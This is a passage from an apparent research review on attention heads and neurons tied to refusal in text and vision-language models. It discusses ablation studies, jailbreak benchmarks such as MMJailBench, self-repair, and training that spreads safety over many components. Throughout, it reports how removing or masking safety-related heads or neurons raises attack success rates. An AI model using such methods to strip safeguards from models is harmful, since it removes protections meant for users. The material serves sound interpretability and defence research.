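Heads that support refusal can work differently in different models. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose removal raised the attack success rate. They then asked whether those heads help the model recognise harm or refuse.

They adapted Zhao, Huang and colleagues' reversed-answer test to separate heads that help recognize harm from heads that simply promote refusal. In this test, an accepting answer means "harmful" and a refusing one means "harmless", so strengthening a recognition head should make the model identify more harmful requests, while strengthening a refusal head should make it identify fewer.

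The table shows the percentage of requests that each model identified as harmful.

| Strength of the heads | Llama 2, harmful requests | Llama 2, harmless requests | Qwen2.5, harmful requests | Qwen2.5, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 51.5 | 0.2 | 97.1 | 0.0 |
| Normal | 89.0 | 0.2 | 97.1 | 0.0 |
| Three times normal | 94.6 | 1.0 | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| Five times normal | 96.2 | 2.0 | 44.6 | 0.0 |

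Llama 2 apparently needs these heads to recognise harm. It missed almost half of the harmful requests without them, and strengthening them helped. Heads that only made affirmative answers more likely could produce part of this pattern, but they should also have made Llama 2 call many more harmless requests harmful. It called at most 2% of harmless requests harmful.

The most informative result for Qwen2.5 is that removing the heads changed nothing, so the model can recognise harm without them, although they affect whether it refuses. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop at high strength to an excessive push towards refusal. That's plausible, but general damage could cause the same drop, since an incoherent answer wouldn't identify a request as harmful either. Strengthening an equal number of random heads in this test would help to distinguish the two explanations.

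Both sets of heads would fall into the same category if judged by attack success alone, but only the Llama 2 heads seem to supply information about harm that the model uses to judge a request. It's too early to call this a general difference between Llama and Qwen models, because the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model in each family and the heads were selected using a single kind of attack.

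Evidence on whether these heads sit at similar depths across models is mixed. In *LongGuard*, the heads that most consistently picked out the unsafe passage were in the middle-to-late layers of guardrails built on Llama, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Chen and colleagues used one method throughout, so this is fairly good evidence that unrelated models contain the same kind of head. However, *When Thinking Backfires* found the most influential refusal heads of a reasoning model in its lower layers, while Yin, Leong and colleagues found refusal-suppressing heads mostly in the deeper layers of other reasoning models. These two studies selected heads in different ways, so the difference in depth may not be due to the models.

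The same method can work better in one model than in another. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) measured how well a refusal direction separates answered from declined requests in three vision-language models. The separation was strongest in Qwen3-VL, weaker in LLaVA-1.6 and weakest in Phi-3-Vision. Interventions showed, however, that Phi-3-Vision's refusals also depend on refusal-related activations. Scoring heads along such a direction would probably find fewer clear cases in Phi-3-Vision, even if as many of its heads contribute to refusals.

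### Does an image leave a model with fewer safety heads?

Zheng and colleagues suggest that vision-language models are easier to attack than text-only ones because they have fewer safety heads. They counted the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose linear probes separated harmful from benign inputs with high accuracy, in three conditions:

- malicious text with no image
- the usual pairs of text and image
- the same kind of pairs, given to a version of LLaVA with additional safety training

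The count was lower with images than with text alone, and refusals fell by 24%. In the version with safety training, the count rose again and refusals increased from 41.92% to 81.28%.

The number of safety heads and the refusal rate moved together, but across only three conditions. Two unrelated measures would put three conditions in the same order one time in six. Judging by the description of the text-only condition, the first two conditions also use the same model, so the same heads became harder to read on different inputs rather than disappearing when the image was added. The number of safety heads therefore depends on both the model and the dataset, and the wording of the text may have changed along with the image.

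Counting heads above a threshold can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose 300 heads each have a probe accuracy of 81% in one condition and 79% in another. With a threshold of 80%, the count falls from 300 to zero, although accuracy has dropped by only two percentage points. Duplication can also inflate the count. If one early head writes a clear harm signal into the residual stream, dozens of later heads may copy it, and each adds to the count.

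The most serious problem is that causation could run the other way. The probes read activations at the end of the prompt, where a coming refusal is easy to detect. Imagine a head that carries no information about harm and only indicates whether the model is about to refuse. If the model refuses 5% of benign requests and the two sets are equally large, using that head to predict harm gives these accuracies:

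$$\text{Before safety training: } \frac{41.9 + 95}{2} \approx 68\% \qquad \text{After: } \frac{81.3 + 95}{2} \approx 88\%$$

The head would be below the 80% threshold before the additional training and above it afterwards. Safety training would then raise the count of "safety heads" only because the model refuses more. Zheng and colleagues could rule this out by repeating the count using only harmful requests that both versions of the model answer.

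So the count is a reasonable sign that something relevant to safety has changed, but it doesn't explain why LLaVA is vulnerable.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, propose instead that models recognise the harm but fail to refuse. They used requests whose text was openly harmful, so that adding an image removed no evidence of harm. Adding a blank image still raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate by 28.13% on one dataset.

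They then compared internal states for three kinds of input: benign requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, linear probes told the three apart almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers, so even the harmful requests that the model answered were distinguishable from benign ones. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk or illegality, which suggests that the model had detected the harm. Results for ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B support the same conclusion.

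The separation between refused and answered requests could partly reflect their content, since a model may refuse some topics more readily than others. But if Wei and colleagues are right, the failure occurs between recognising harm and refusing. A model could then keep all its harm-informative heads when an image is added and still become less safe, so counting those heads would not reveal the problem.

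The two explanations may apply to different inputs. Much of the harmful content in the benchmark Zheng and colleagues used is in the image, where the model can fail to detect it, whereas Wei and colleagues kept the harmful content in the text.

Images don't weaken refusals in every model, either. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten newer vision-language models on directly harmful requests, with no image, a blank image and several other kinds of image. Five refused more than 90% of the requests in every condition. Qwen2.5-VL-7B resembled LLaVA, refusing 90.7% of requests without an image and 76.9% with a harmful one. Qwen3-VL-2B did the opposite, refusing 85.6% without an image and between 88% and 99% with one, even a blank one. The hypothesis that vision always removes safety heads can't explain these results.

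Whether a harmful request is typed or shown in an image affects attack success in some models and barely matters in others. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 16 models on the same harmful requests in both formats. The attack success rate differed by 50.5 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 but by only 0.8 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across all 16 models, the average success rate was 40.6% for requests inside images and 50.7% for typed ones, and misread text explains only a small part of that gap. If individual heads cause these differences, a head that responds to harmful requests only when they are typed is more likely to be found in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 than in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

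Wang and colleagues also looked inside one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, comparing harmful requests with an image that suggested official approval to matched requests with an image of something dangerous. At each layer, they measured how much the last position of the prompt attended to harm-related words and to the image. The model's internal states for the two kinds of image diverged most sharply at one late layer. At that layer, the last position attended less to both the harm-related words and the image when the image suggested approval.

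Some attention must therefore have moved to parts of the prompt other than the words and the picture. The measurements describe whole layers, so they can't distinguish a small change in many heads from a large change in one or two. They also don't show what the heads output.

A comparison of attention to text and images is also weaker if the model responds differently to the two. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* found much less attention to risky image regions than to harmful words, but it compared text requests that models reliably refused with image-based requests that they failed to refuse. Part of that gap may therefore reflect whether the model refused rather than whether the request used text or images. Adding image-based requests that the models did refuse would help to separate the two effects.

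### One type of head transfers and another doesn't

The most thorough transfer test concerns medical errors, not harmful requests. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines two failures in vision-language models that answer questions about medical images. In the first, a misleading sentence in the prompt overrides what the image shows. In the second, the model gives a definite answer instead of "unknown" after the researchers black out the part of the image needed for a diagnosis.

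For each failure, Zhu and colleagues selected heads whose removal reduced it with little damage to ordinary answers. They call the heads behind the first failure "arbitration heads" and those behind the second "brake heads". The second name is confusing because removing these heads makes the model hold back more often. The two lists did not overlap in either of the models they checked. Neither type is a safety head in the usual sense, but answering "unknown" is similar to refusing, and the tests cover new datasets and new models.

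The table shows the improvement in percentage points after removing different sets of heads. For arbitration heads, this is the increase in how often the model resisted the misleading sentence, and for brake heads, the increase in "unknown" answers. The figures for a model's own heads and for random heads come from the study's main experiments. For arbitration, those experiments put the misleading sentence just before the question, as the transfer tests seem to do.

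| Heads tested | Model and dataset | Own heads | From another dataset | From the other model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | Hulu-Med 4B, VQA-RAD | 30.3 | 30.8 | 18.0 | 3.9 |
| Arbitration | Hulu-Med 4B, SLAKE | 12.1 | 12.4 | 5.1 | −1.6 |
| Arbitration | InternVL3.5 4B, VQA-RAD | 14.3 | 13.7 | 12.0 | −2.3 |
| Arbitration | InternVL3.5 4B, SLAKE | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | −9.6 |
| Brake | Hulu-Med 4B, SLAKE | 27.3 | 4.6 | −3.0 | 7.6 |
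| Brake | Hulu-Med 4B, HealMed-VQA | 19.8 | 21.6 | −2.8 | 8.4 |
| Brake | InternVL3.5 4B, SLAKE | 9.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | −6.5 |
| Brake | InternVL3.5 4B, HealMed-VQA | 12.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Arbitration heads transferred well. In three of the four cases, heads found on one dataset worked about as well on the other dataset as heads found on that dataset itself. Heads from the other model helped every time, though sometimes much less.

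Brake heads mostly did not transfer. Those found in Hulu-Med on SLAKE worked well on HealMed-VQA, but those found on HealMed-VQA helped less on SLAKE than random heads did, so testing only the first direction would have wrongly suggested that brake heads generalise. Transfer between models had almost no effect or was slightly harmful.

The transfer between models is probably consistent with the rule that head numbers are comparable only between related models. Hulu-Med 4B and InternVL3.5 4B both have 36 layers of 32 heads and build on Alibaba's Qwen models, so they very likely inherited their head numbers from a common ancestor. Arbitration heads also lie in a broad band of middle layers in both models, so a list from the other model might help simply by removing heads from the right layers. Removing random heads from those same layers would be a fairer comparison.

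The choice of examples can change the list of heads even within one dataset. Zhu and colleagues normally selected arbitration heads using only questions the model answered correctly before they added the misleading sentence. When about 80% of the questions met that condition, the new list overlapped with the original by 65–80%. When only 50% did, the overlap fell to 10–25%, apparently because the harder questions added heads involved in guessing or uncertainty. A search for safety heads could have the same problem if the model doesn't understand some of the harmful requests.

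Evidence that safety heads transfer between datasets is more limited. When Zhou and colleagues flattened attention in Llama 2, they found much the same heads on different sets of harmful queries, but the heads they found by shrinking head outputs were less consistent. Zheng and colleagues' detector transferred to a second benchmark, which shows that its heads stay harm-informative there but not that they stay refusal-supporting. Basile and colleagues found that image datasets with related content shared many heads, so agreement between two sets of harmful prompts may also depend on how similar their subjects are.

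### Which models have researchers tested?

Most head-level experiments on harmful requests use open models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. The text-only models are mainly versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. The vision-language models are mainly LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT and the first Qwen-VL, all from 2023.

Studies of newer multimodal models tend to examine either attention heads or harmful requests, but not both. Gandikota and Bau traced gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, and Zhu and colleagues examined heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5 4B, but neither study concerns harmful requests. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* covers harmful requests and includes Qwen3-VL-32B, but it examines neurons, not heads. Wang and colleagues measured attention in Gemma 3 by layer, not by head. This may be changing, as *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work that steers refusals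 in vision-language models through heads selected with probes. It also cites evidence that text and images share safety neurons unevenly.

The effect of removing arbitration heads may also depend on model size. On VQA-RAD, removing them reduced how often Hulu-Med followed a misleading sentence by 30.3 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter version, 21.8 in the 7-billion version and 3.7 in the 14-billion version. The largest version rarely made this mistake even before the heads were removed, but its proportional reduction was also smaller, at 35% compared with 68% in the smallest. Larger models may spread the same function over more heads, but three sizes of one medical model are too few to establish a trend.

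The models that resist attacks best are the hardest to study at the level of attention heads because their weights are not public. In *MMJailBench*, the average attack success rate was 2.2% for GPT-5 and 9.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the eight open models, it ranged from 19.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 72.2% for GLM-4.1V-9B. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model for the next head-level study of harm, since it refuses far more reliably than LLaVA and researchers have already identified some of its general-purpose heads.

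## Is a single head the right unit?

An attention head often has more than one job and often shares a job with other heads, but labels such as "harm-selective" and "refusal-supporting" imply that each head has a single job of its own. A head can write several unrelated features to the residual stream, where a feature is a direction that represents one thing, such as "this text is about pets". Several heads can also write the same feature together.

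### One head, several features

A head's output can carry many features. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head works with vectors of 128 numbers, so it can write up to 128 features in perpendicular directions, and more if they interfere with each other slightly.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for these features in text-only models. A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. The researchers joined the outputs of all heads in a layer into one long vector $z$, which the autoencoder approximates:

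$$z = \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to explain. Because $z$ consists of one block of numbers per head, so does each direction $d_i$. The relative lengths of these blocks indicate which heads write the feature:

$$\text{share of head } k = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

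If a layer has three heads and a feature's blocks have lengths 3, 1 and 0, the first head's share is 75% and the second's is 25%.

Kissane and colleagues applied this to all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, a text model from 2019. For each head, they inspected the ten features with the highest shares and judged whether those features had anything in common.

| The ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
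|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 10% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 6% |
| In two clear groups | 4 | 3% |
| More mixed | 118 | 82% |

They conclude that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles, counting every row but the top one. Ignoring the minor exceptions in the second row would lower the figure to 85%.

One head's autoencoder features suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completes web addresses. To check this without relying on the autoencoder, the researchers built a test for each task and removed each head in that layer in turn. On both tests, removing this head increased the model's error the most.

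Looking at only ten features can make a head seem simpler than it is. The dictionary for one layer has more than 44,000 entries, or over 3,600 for each of its 12 heads, so ten is a tiny sample even if many entries are hardly ever active. The sample is also not random. If a head's top ten features all concern months, a less prominent role in completing web addresses won't show up in the list. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence that a head has a single role. Ranking by share also favours features that come almost entirely from one head, so it tends to miss those that several heads write together.

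For these reasons they call their figure a lower bound, but it could also be too high. One head's ten features all tracked what the text was about. The annotator assigned the head several roles because some of the subjects were unrelated, although "context head" would describe all ten features. Similarly, a head that responds to weapons, fraud and self-harm has three roles or one, depending on how broadly the researcher defines the category. The features may not be reliable units either, since *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden redundancy among them and finds that a single feature can have several meanings.

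### One feature, several heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite problem, in which one function is spread over several heads. Its method trains a substitute for each attention layer, made of many simple units that can each write in only one direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads in each layer, and only 128 are active at any token.

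About 25% of the learned units were spread across several of the original heads. For example, one unit that predicts the word "you" when an earlier phrase repeats drew almost equally on two heads. Several units can also share a task. In the substitute model, three units together identify the number 36 in "36+62=", because 36 is the only number that all three respond to. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8.

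A search that tests heads one at a time can miss a harm feature that is spread across many heads. Suppose 16 heads in a layer each carry a weak harm signal, with average scores on harmful and benign inputs half a standard deviation apart. The best threshold on one head's score gives an accuracy of Φ(0.25), or about 60%. If the noise in the heads is independent, adding the 16 scores multiplies the gap between the averages by 16 but the standard deviation only by 4. The averages are then two standard deviations apart, and accuracy rises to Φ(1), or about 84%. A researcher who tested each head against an 80% cut-off would find no harm-informative heads in this layer, even though the heads' combined score passes the cut-off.

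Studies of larger models have divided heads into smaller parts but have not yet repeated the GPT-2 count. In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found units that keep attending to words about one subject, such as the presidency, alcohol addiction or medication instructions, throughout the rest of a sentence. Units like these could easily separate some harmful prompts from benign ones without responding to harm. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers ten text models of up to 32 billion parameters. It splits each head into channels by applying singular value decomposition to the head's matrices, so that each channel can have its own description.

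None of these studies covers a vision-language model, but Che and colleagues found overlap between heads for counting and heads for other visual tasks, which suggests that heads in those models also have several roles. The survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) suggests that each head has more functions in larger models. If that's right, the figure for GPT-2 Small may understate the problem in the models people use today.

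### Why removing a head can have little effect

When a researcher removes a head, other heads may still write the same features, and the model may compensate through self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads in several families of text models. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities). If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by that amount. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change and this expected change:

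$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

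Part of the compensation happens without any backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after removal:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

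Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is less than half of the expected drop of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

Later components account for much of the rest. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed a whole attention layer, and another layer compensated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when three heads that copy a name into the answer are removed from GPT-2 Small, some later heads copy the name more strongly, while others, which normally lower the name's logit, lower it less.

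Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components are not dormant backups that switch on in an emergency. In their account, these components oppose the main signal all the time, and the opposition fades when the signal does. They describe a component's contribution to the correct answer as a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

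λ is the strength of the main signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it favours the opposite answer. A component with a negative γ is a **counterweight**. If it contributes 1 on its own and γ is −1.5, its total contribution is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 in the intact model and 1 after the signal is removed. An experiment that tested only those two cases would seem to show a backup switching on.

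Ahmad and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B whether statements were true, and found two neurons that together carried 53.9% of its preference for the correct answer. A later neuron opposed the correct answer in the intact model, with a contribution of −2.1, but its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened the main signal and then reversed it. Across four models, they tested 81 later components and found that the contributions of 68 had a reliable slope against the main signal. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, meaning that their contributions moved in the opposite direction to the main signal. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed a linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

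This is good evidence against dormant backups in these two tasks, though three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit and neither task involves refusals. If refusals work the same way, some heads that appear to suppress refusal may counteract heads that support it. Yin, Leong and colleagues, who removed refusal-suppressing heads from reasoning models, also say that self-repair limits what ablation can achieve.

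*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) provides more direct evidence about refusals. The study began with a large set of components through which an intervention could change refusals, then left them out one at a time. The intervention's effect hardly changed in any of the models, so no single component was a bottleneck while the others were present. A small effect from removing one head is therefore poor evidence that the head is irrelevant.

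Heads that look redundant can do different jobs. Kissane and colleagues compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Both continue a repeated pattern, but one does so mainly when at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text. When the researchers changed real examples so that only one token matched, this head's average attention to the predicted continuation fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43. The two heads would look interchangeable on a test set with only long repetitions.

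### Training can spread safety over more heads

How much a refusal depends on a few heads is partly a result of training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* tested this in four text-only chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers scored every head by the size of its projection on the refusal direction $r$ at the last token:

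$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Here $O_h$ is what head *h* adds to the residual stream. Growing numbers of the highest-scoring heads were then masked, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

Masking a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. With around 200 masked, out of 784 or 1,024 depending on the model, the output became very short or incoherent. One of the Qwen models increasingly replied that it was "not sure what you mean", which reflects confusion rather than caution. It gave no such replies with 50 heads masked, but they made up 4% of its replies with 100 masked and 46% with 200.

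Like Ships, the score uses only harmful requests and doesn't account for whether a head pushes towards or against refusal, so a high score doesn't show that a head is specific to harm. "A few" also understates the number of heads, since 50 is about 5% of the total in the larger models. The main results lack a comparison with random heads.

To spread safety more widely, the researchers fine-tuned each model with attention-head dropout:

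1. They collected the model's own answers to 256 harmful instructions and to a set of benign ones.
2. While training on the harmful instructions, they switched off each head at random with a probability of one half, and doubled the output of the remaining heads to keep the average the same.
3. While training on the benign instructions, they left all heads on, to preserve ordinary behaviour.
4. After training, they used the model with all its heads.

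Because any head might be missing at a given training step, the model can't rely on a small fixed group to produce refusals. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers masked more heads. The models also resisted jailbreaks better. Under one automated attack, the share of harmful answers fell from 71% to 0% in Llama 2 and from 100% to 21% in Qwen2. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell by at most 1.2 percentage points, and refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming rose or fell by less than three points.

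The main experiments compare these models with the originals, not with models that received the same extra training without dropout, so some of the improvement could come from the extra refusal training. The projection score could also be worse at finding the important heads after training. Masking the top-scoring heads would then do less damage even if safety were still concentrated in a few heads.

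*No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, though for feed-forward neurons instead of heads. During training, they masked the neurons that contributed most to refusals and randomly dropped some of the others. The table gives the attack success rate in their most severe test, which removes safety-related neurons from the finished model.

| Model | Original | Ordinary safety training | Distributed training |
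|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 78% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 81% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56% | 7% | 2% |

In the Qwen models, ordinary safety training helped little, and distributed training accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In the Llama model, ordinary training alone produced most of the improvement, so extra practice at refusing can sometimes be the main cause. Xie and colleagues also report that their method had the lowest attack success rates in two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, where they changed only the language-model part.

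A similar method, *NeuronGuard* (2026), updates its list of safety-critical neurons regularly during training, because a list made at the start soon goes out of date. A published list of safety heads could also go out of date when a developer trains the model further.

### Circuits that cross heads and neurons

A **circuit** is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) search for safety circuits that can contain both heads and neurons. They give every component a switch and train all the switches together, rather than scoring each component separately. One set of switches must leave a small circuit that still refuses harmful requests. Another must leave a large remainder that no longer refuses them but otherwise behaves normally. A penalty keeps the circuit small and limits the overlap between the two.

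Yu and colleagues also repeated the search with only heads or only neurons, so their study directly tests the choice of unit. The table shows what happened in Llama-3.1-8B when they removed the components each search found.

| | Intact model | Heads and neurons | Heads only | Neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 0% | 3.03% | 8.89% | – |
| Neurons removed | 0% | 0.79% | – | 0.32% |
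| Attack success, familiar requests | 0.8% | 96.9% | 60.2% | 96.1% |
| Attack success, new benchmark | 7.9% | 81.5% | 60.0% | 96.6% |
| MMLU score | 69.7% | 64.2% | 59.3% | 64.2% |

Heads were the worst unit in this comparison. The heads-only search removed almost three times as many heads as the mixed search, but it affected refusals less and damaged general knowledge more. We would expect this if many heads contribute to refusals and also have other roles, since removing a whole head removes all of its roles.

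Attention may still matter for refusals despite this result. Yu and colleagues define a neuron as any single output of a weight matrix, including those inside attention layers, so the neurons-only circuit may contain parts of heads. Removing neurons that produce the refusal would also have a large effect even if heads had supplied the information about harm. And a search over many small units has more ways to succeed than a search over about a thousand large ones.

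The circuit found also depends on the search criterion. The set whose removal ended most refusals contained about 3% of heads and 0.8% of neurons. The set that was enough on its own to keep attack success at zero contained only 0.3% of heads but 1.4% of neurons. Yu and colleagues treat both as the model's safety circuit, but most of the heads in the first set can't be in the second. The test of the second set is also weak, because a circuit that refused every request or produced gibberish would have an attack success rate of zero.

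The method is still useful in practice. When Yu and colleagues protected the circuit while training the model to be more helpful, the share of harmless answers to a set of harmful requests fell from 95.0% to about 94.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 89.3%.

### Which claims survive a change of unit?

Heads have practical advantages. The architecture defines them, so researchers who study the same model agree on what its heads are, and they can measure all of them in a single run of the model. Smaller units require more compute and are less certain. A substitute that He and colleagues built for one attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 512 million parameters, eight times as many as the original, and most of its units are inactive. It also leaves part of the layer's output unexplained and can't represent a function that spans several layers. Directions take little compute to find, but a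 refusal direction doesn't identify the components that write it. Circuits come closest to a full account of a behaviour, but which components they include depends on how the search is done.

The claim that a head is harm-informative depends least on whether a single head is the right unit. If a head's output differs between harmful and benign inputs, that remains true even if the head contains many features or other heads carry the same information. "Refusal-supporting" can still describe what happens when a researcher removes the head in a particular way, but this doesn't show that supporting refusals is the head's function, because removal also disrupts everything else the head does.

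A head may be general in its activity but still be made up of specialised features. Suppose a head contains 20 features, each independently active on 10% of inputs. All 20 are inactive on 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of inputs, so the head is active on the other 88% and looks general. One of the 20 could be active only on harmful content.

The harm-selective claim is the most fragile, because one unrelated feature that is often active on harmless text makes it false for the whole head, even if the head also contains a perfectly harm-selective feature. If most heads in large models have several roles, as they do in GPT-2 Small, harm-selective heads are probably rare, and harm-selective features may be easier to find.

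## What evidence would justify each label?

Researchers have no agreed standard for labelling attention heads. The procedure below draws on the experiments with heads and on methods from statistics, drug safety and neuropsychology. Its numerical limits are illustrative, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ones.

A search through a thousand heads can easily produce false positives. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for an untrained BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with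 whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Before looking at any results, choose the activity measure, the threshold, the method of removal and the results that would count against each label.
2. Collect benign inputs from many domains, languages and image types, and harmful inputs from many categories. Include matched pairs and a crossed design, to separate harm from wording, topic and refusal.
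3. Score every head on one dataset and pick a few candidates.
4. Test only the candidates on datasets from other sources. Run the same analysis with shuffled labels and on a copy of the model with random weights.
5. Remove the candidates, alone and together, and compare the effect with that of removing other heads from the same layers.
6. Repeat the whole procedure on other models.

Choosing the threshold in advance prevents the results from influencing it. Yin and colleagues justify their overlap threshold of 0.5 partly by saying that it gives balanced numbers of attack-suppressed and attack-strengthened heads, which they could only have known after seeing the results.

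The method of removal matters just as much. Jiang and colleagues compared two methods in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When they scaled the heads for recalling facts to nearly zero, the model still answered 57% of the relevant questions correctly. When they replaced the heads' outputs with an average from questions about another function, it answered 10% correctly. The mathematics heads showed the opposite pattern, with 2% correct after scaling and 37% after replacement. A researcher who picked the method after seeing the results could make either group of heads look more or less important.

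Output length is the measure that suits the general and harm-selective labels, but it needs to be scaled for each layer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that in Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 may be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last. One solution is to divide a head's output length by its layer's average on a fixed set of reference inputs. The divisor is then the same for every test input, so the ratio changes only when the head's own output length does. If a head counts as active when this ratio reaches 0.5 at any position, harmful and benign inputs should have similar numbers of tokens, since a longer input gives the head more chances to reach the threshold.

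The need to test heads on varied benign inputs is easy to overlook. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines heads that help language models interpret ambiguous words. When the position or part of speech of the ambiguous word changed, the heads in a model with 410 million parameters behaved much more consistently than those in a model with 14 million. This is a demanding test of whether the heads work on ambiguous words in general, but the paper explicitly leaves open whether they do the same for every word, ambiguous or not. Similarly, a study that measures heads only on harmful inputs can't show whether they do the same thing on benign ones.

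For step 4, Basile and colleagues set a useful minimum by choosing heads on training questions and measuring the effect on separate ones. But separate questions from the same collection share its quirks, so measuring the effect on questions from a second source is better.

The labels need different evidence:

| Label | Evidence needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General | Activity on nearly all inputs in every domain and harmful category | Inactivity throughout one domain |
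| Harm-selective | Activity on most harmful inputs and almost no benign ones, including benign ones that sound dangerous | Regular activity in one benign domain |
| Harm-informative | Output that separates harmful from benign inputs in matched pairs and on new datasets | Chance-level separation once wording and topic match |
| Refusal-supporting | A larger fall in refusals than control heads produce, with coherent harmful answers in their place | No change in refusals, even after removing likely substitutes as well |

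### How many inputs does "all" require?

"This head fires on all inputs" is a universal claim, so no finite number of successes can prove it. A sample can only limit how often the head fails. If a head is inactive on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record:

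$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 inputs and no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Drug-safety researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that finding no adverse events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. It recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for adverse events. For attention heads, a thorough search covers every position in the input.

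The limit of 1% applies only to the population the researcher sampled. Three hundred English questions about photographs provide no evidence about Arabic text or X-rays. The inputs must also be independent, because 300 rewordings of 30 questions provide little more evidence than 30 inputs.

A head can have a low limit on its overall failure rate and still never fire in one domain. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or gender. If the 300 inputs are split evenly across 30 domains, each domain has only ten, and a head that fires on all ten could still have a failure rate of up to 26% in that domain. With 100 inputs per domain, that limit falls to 3%.

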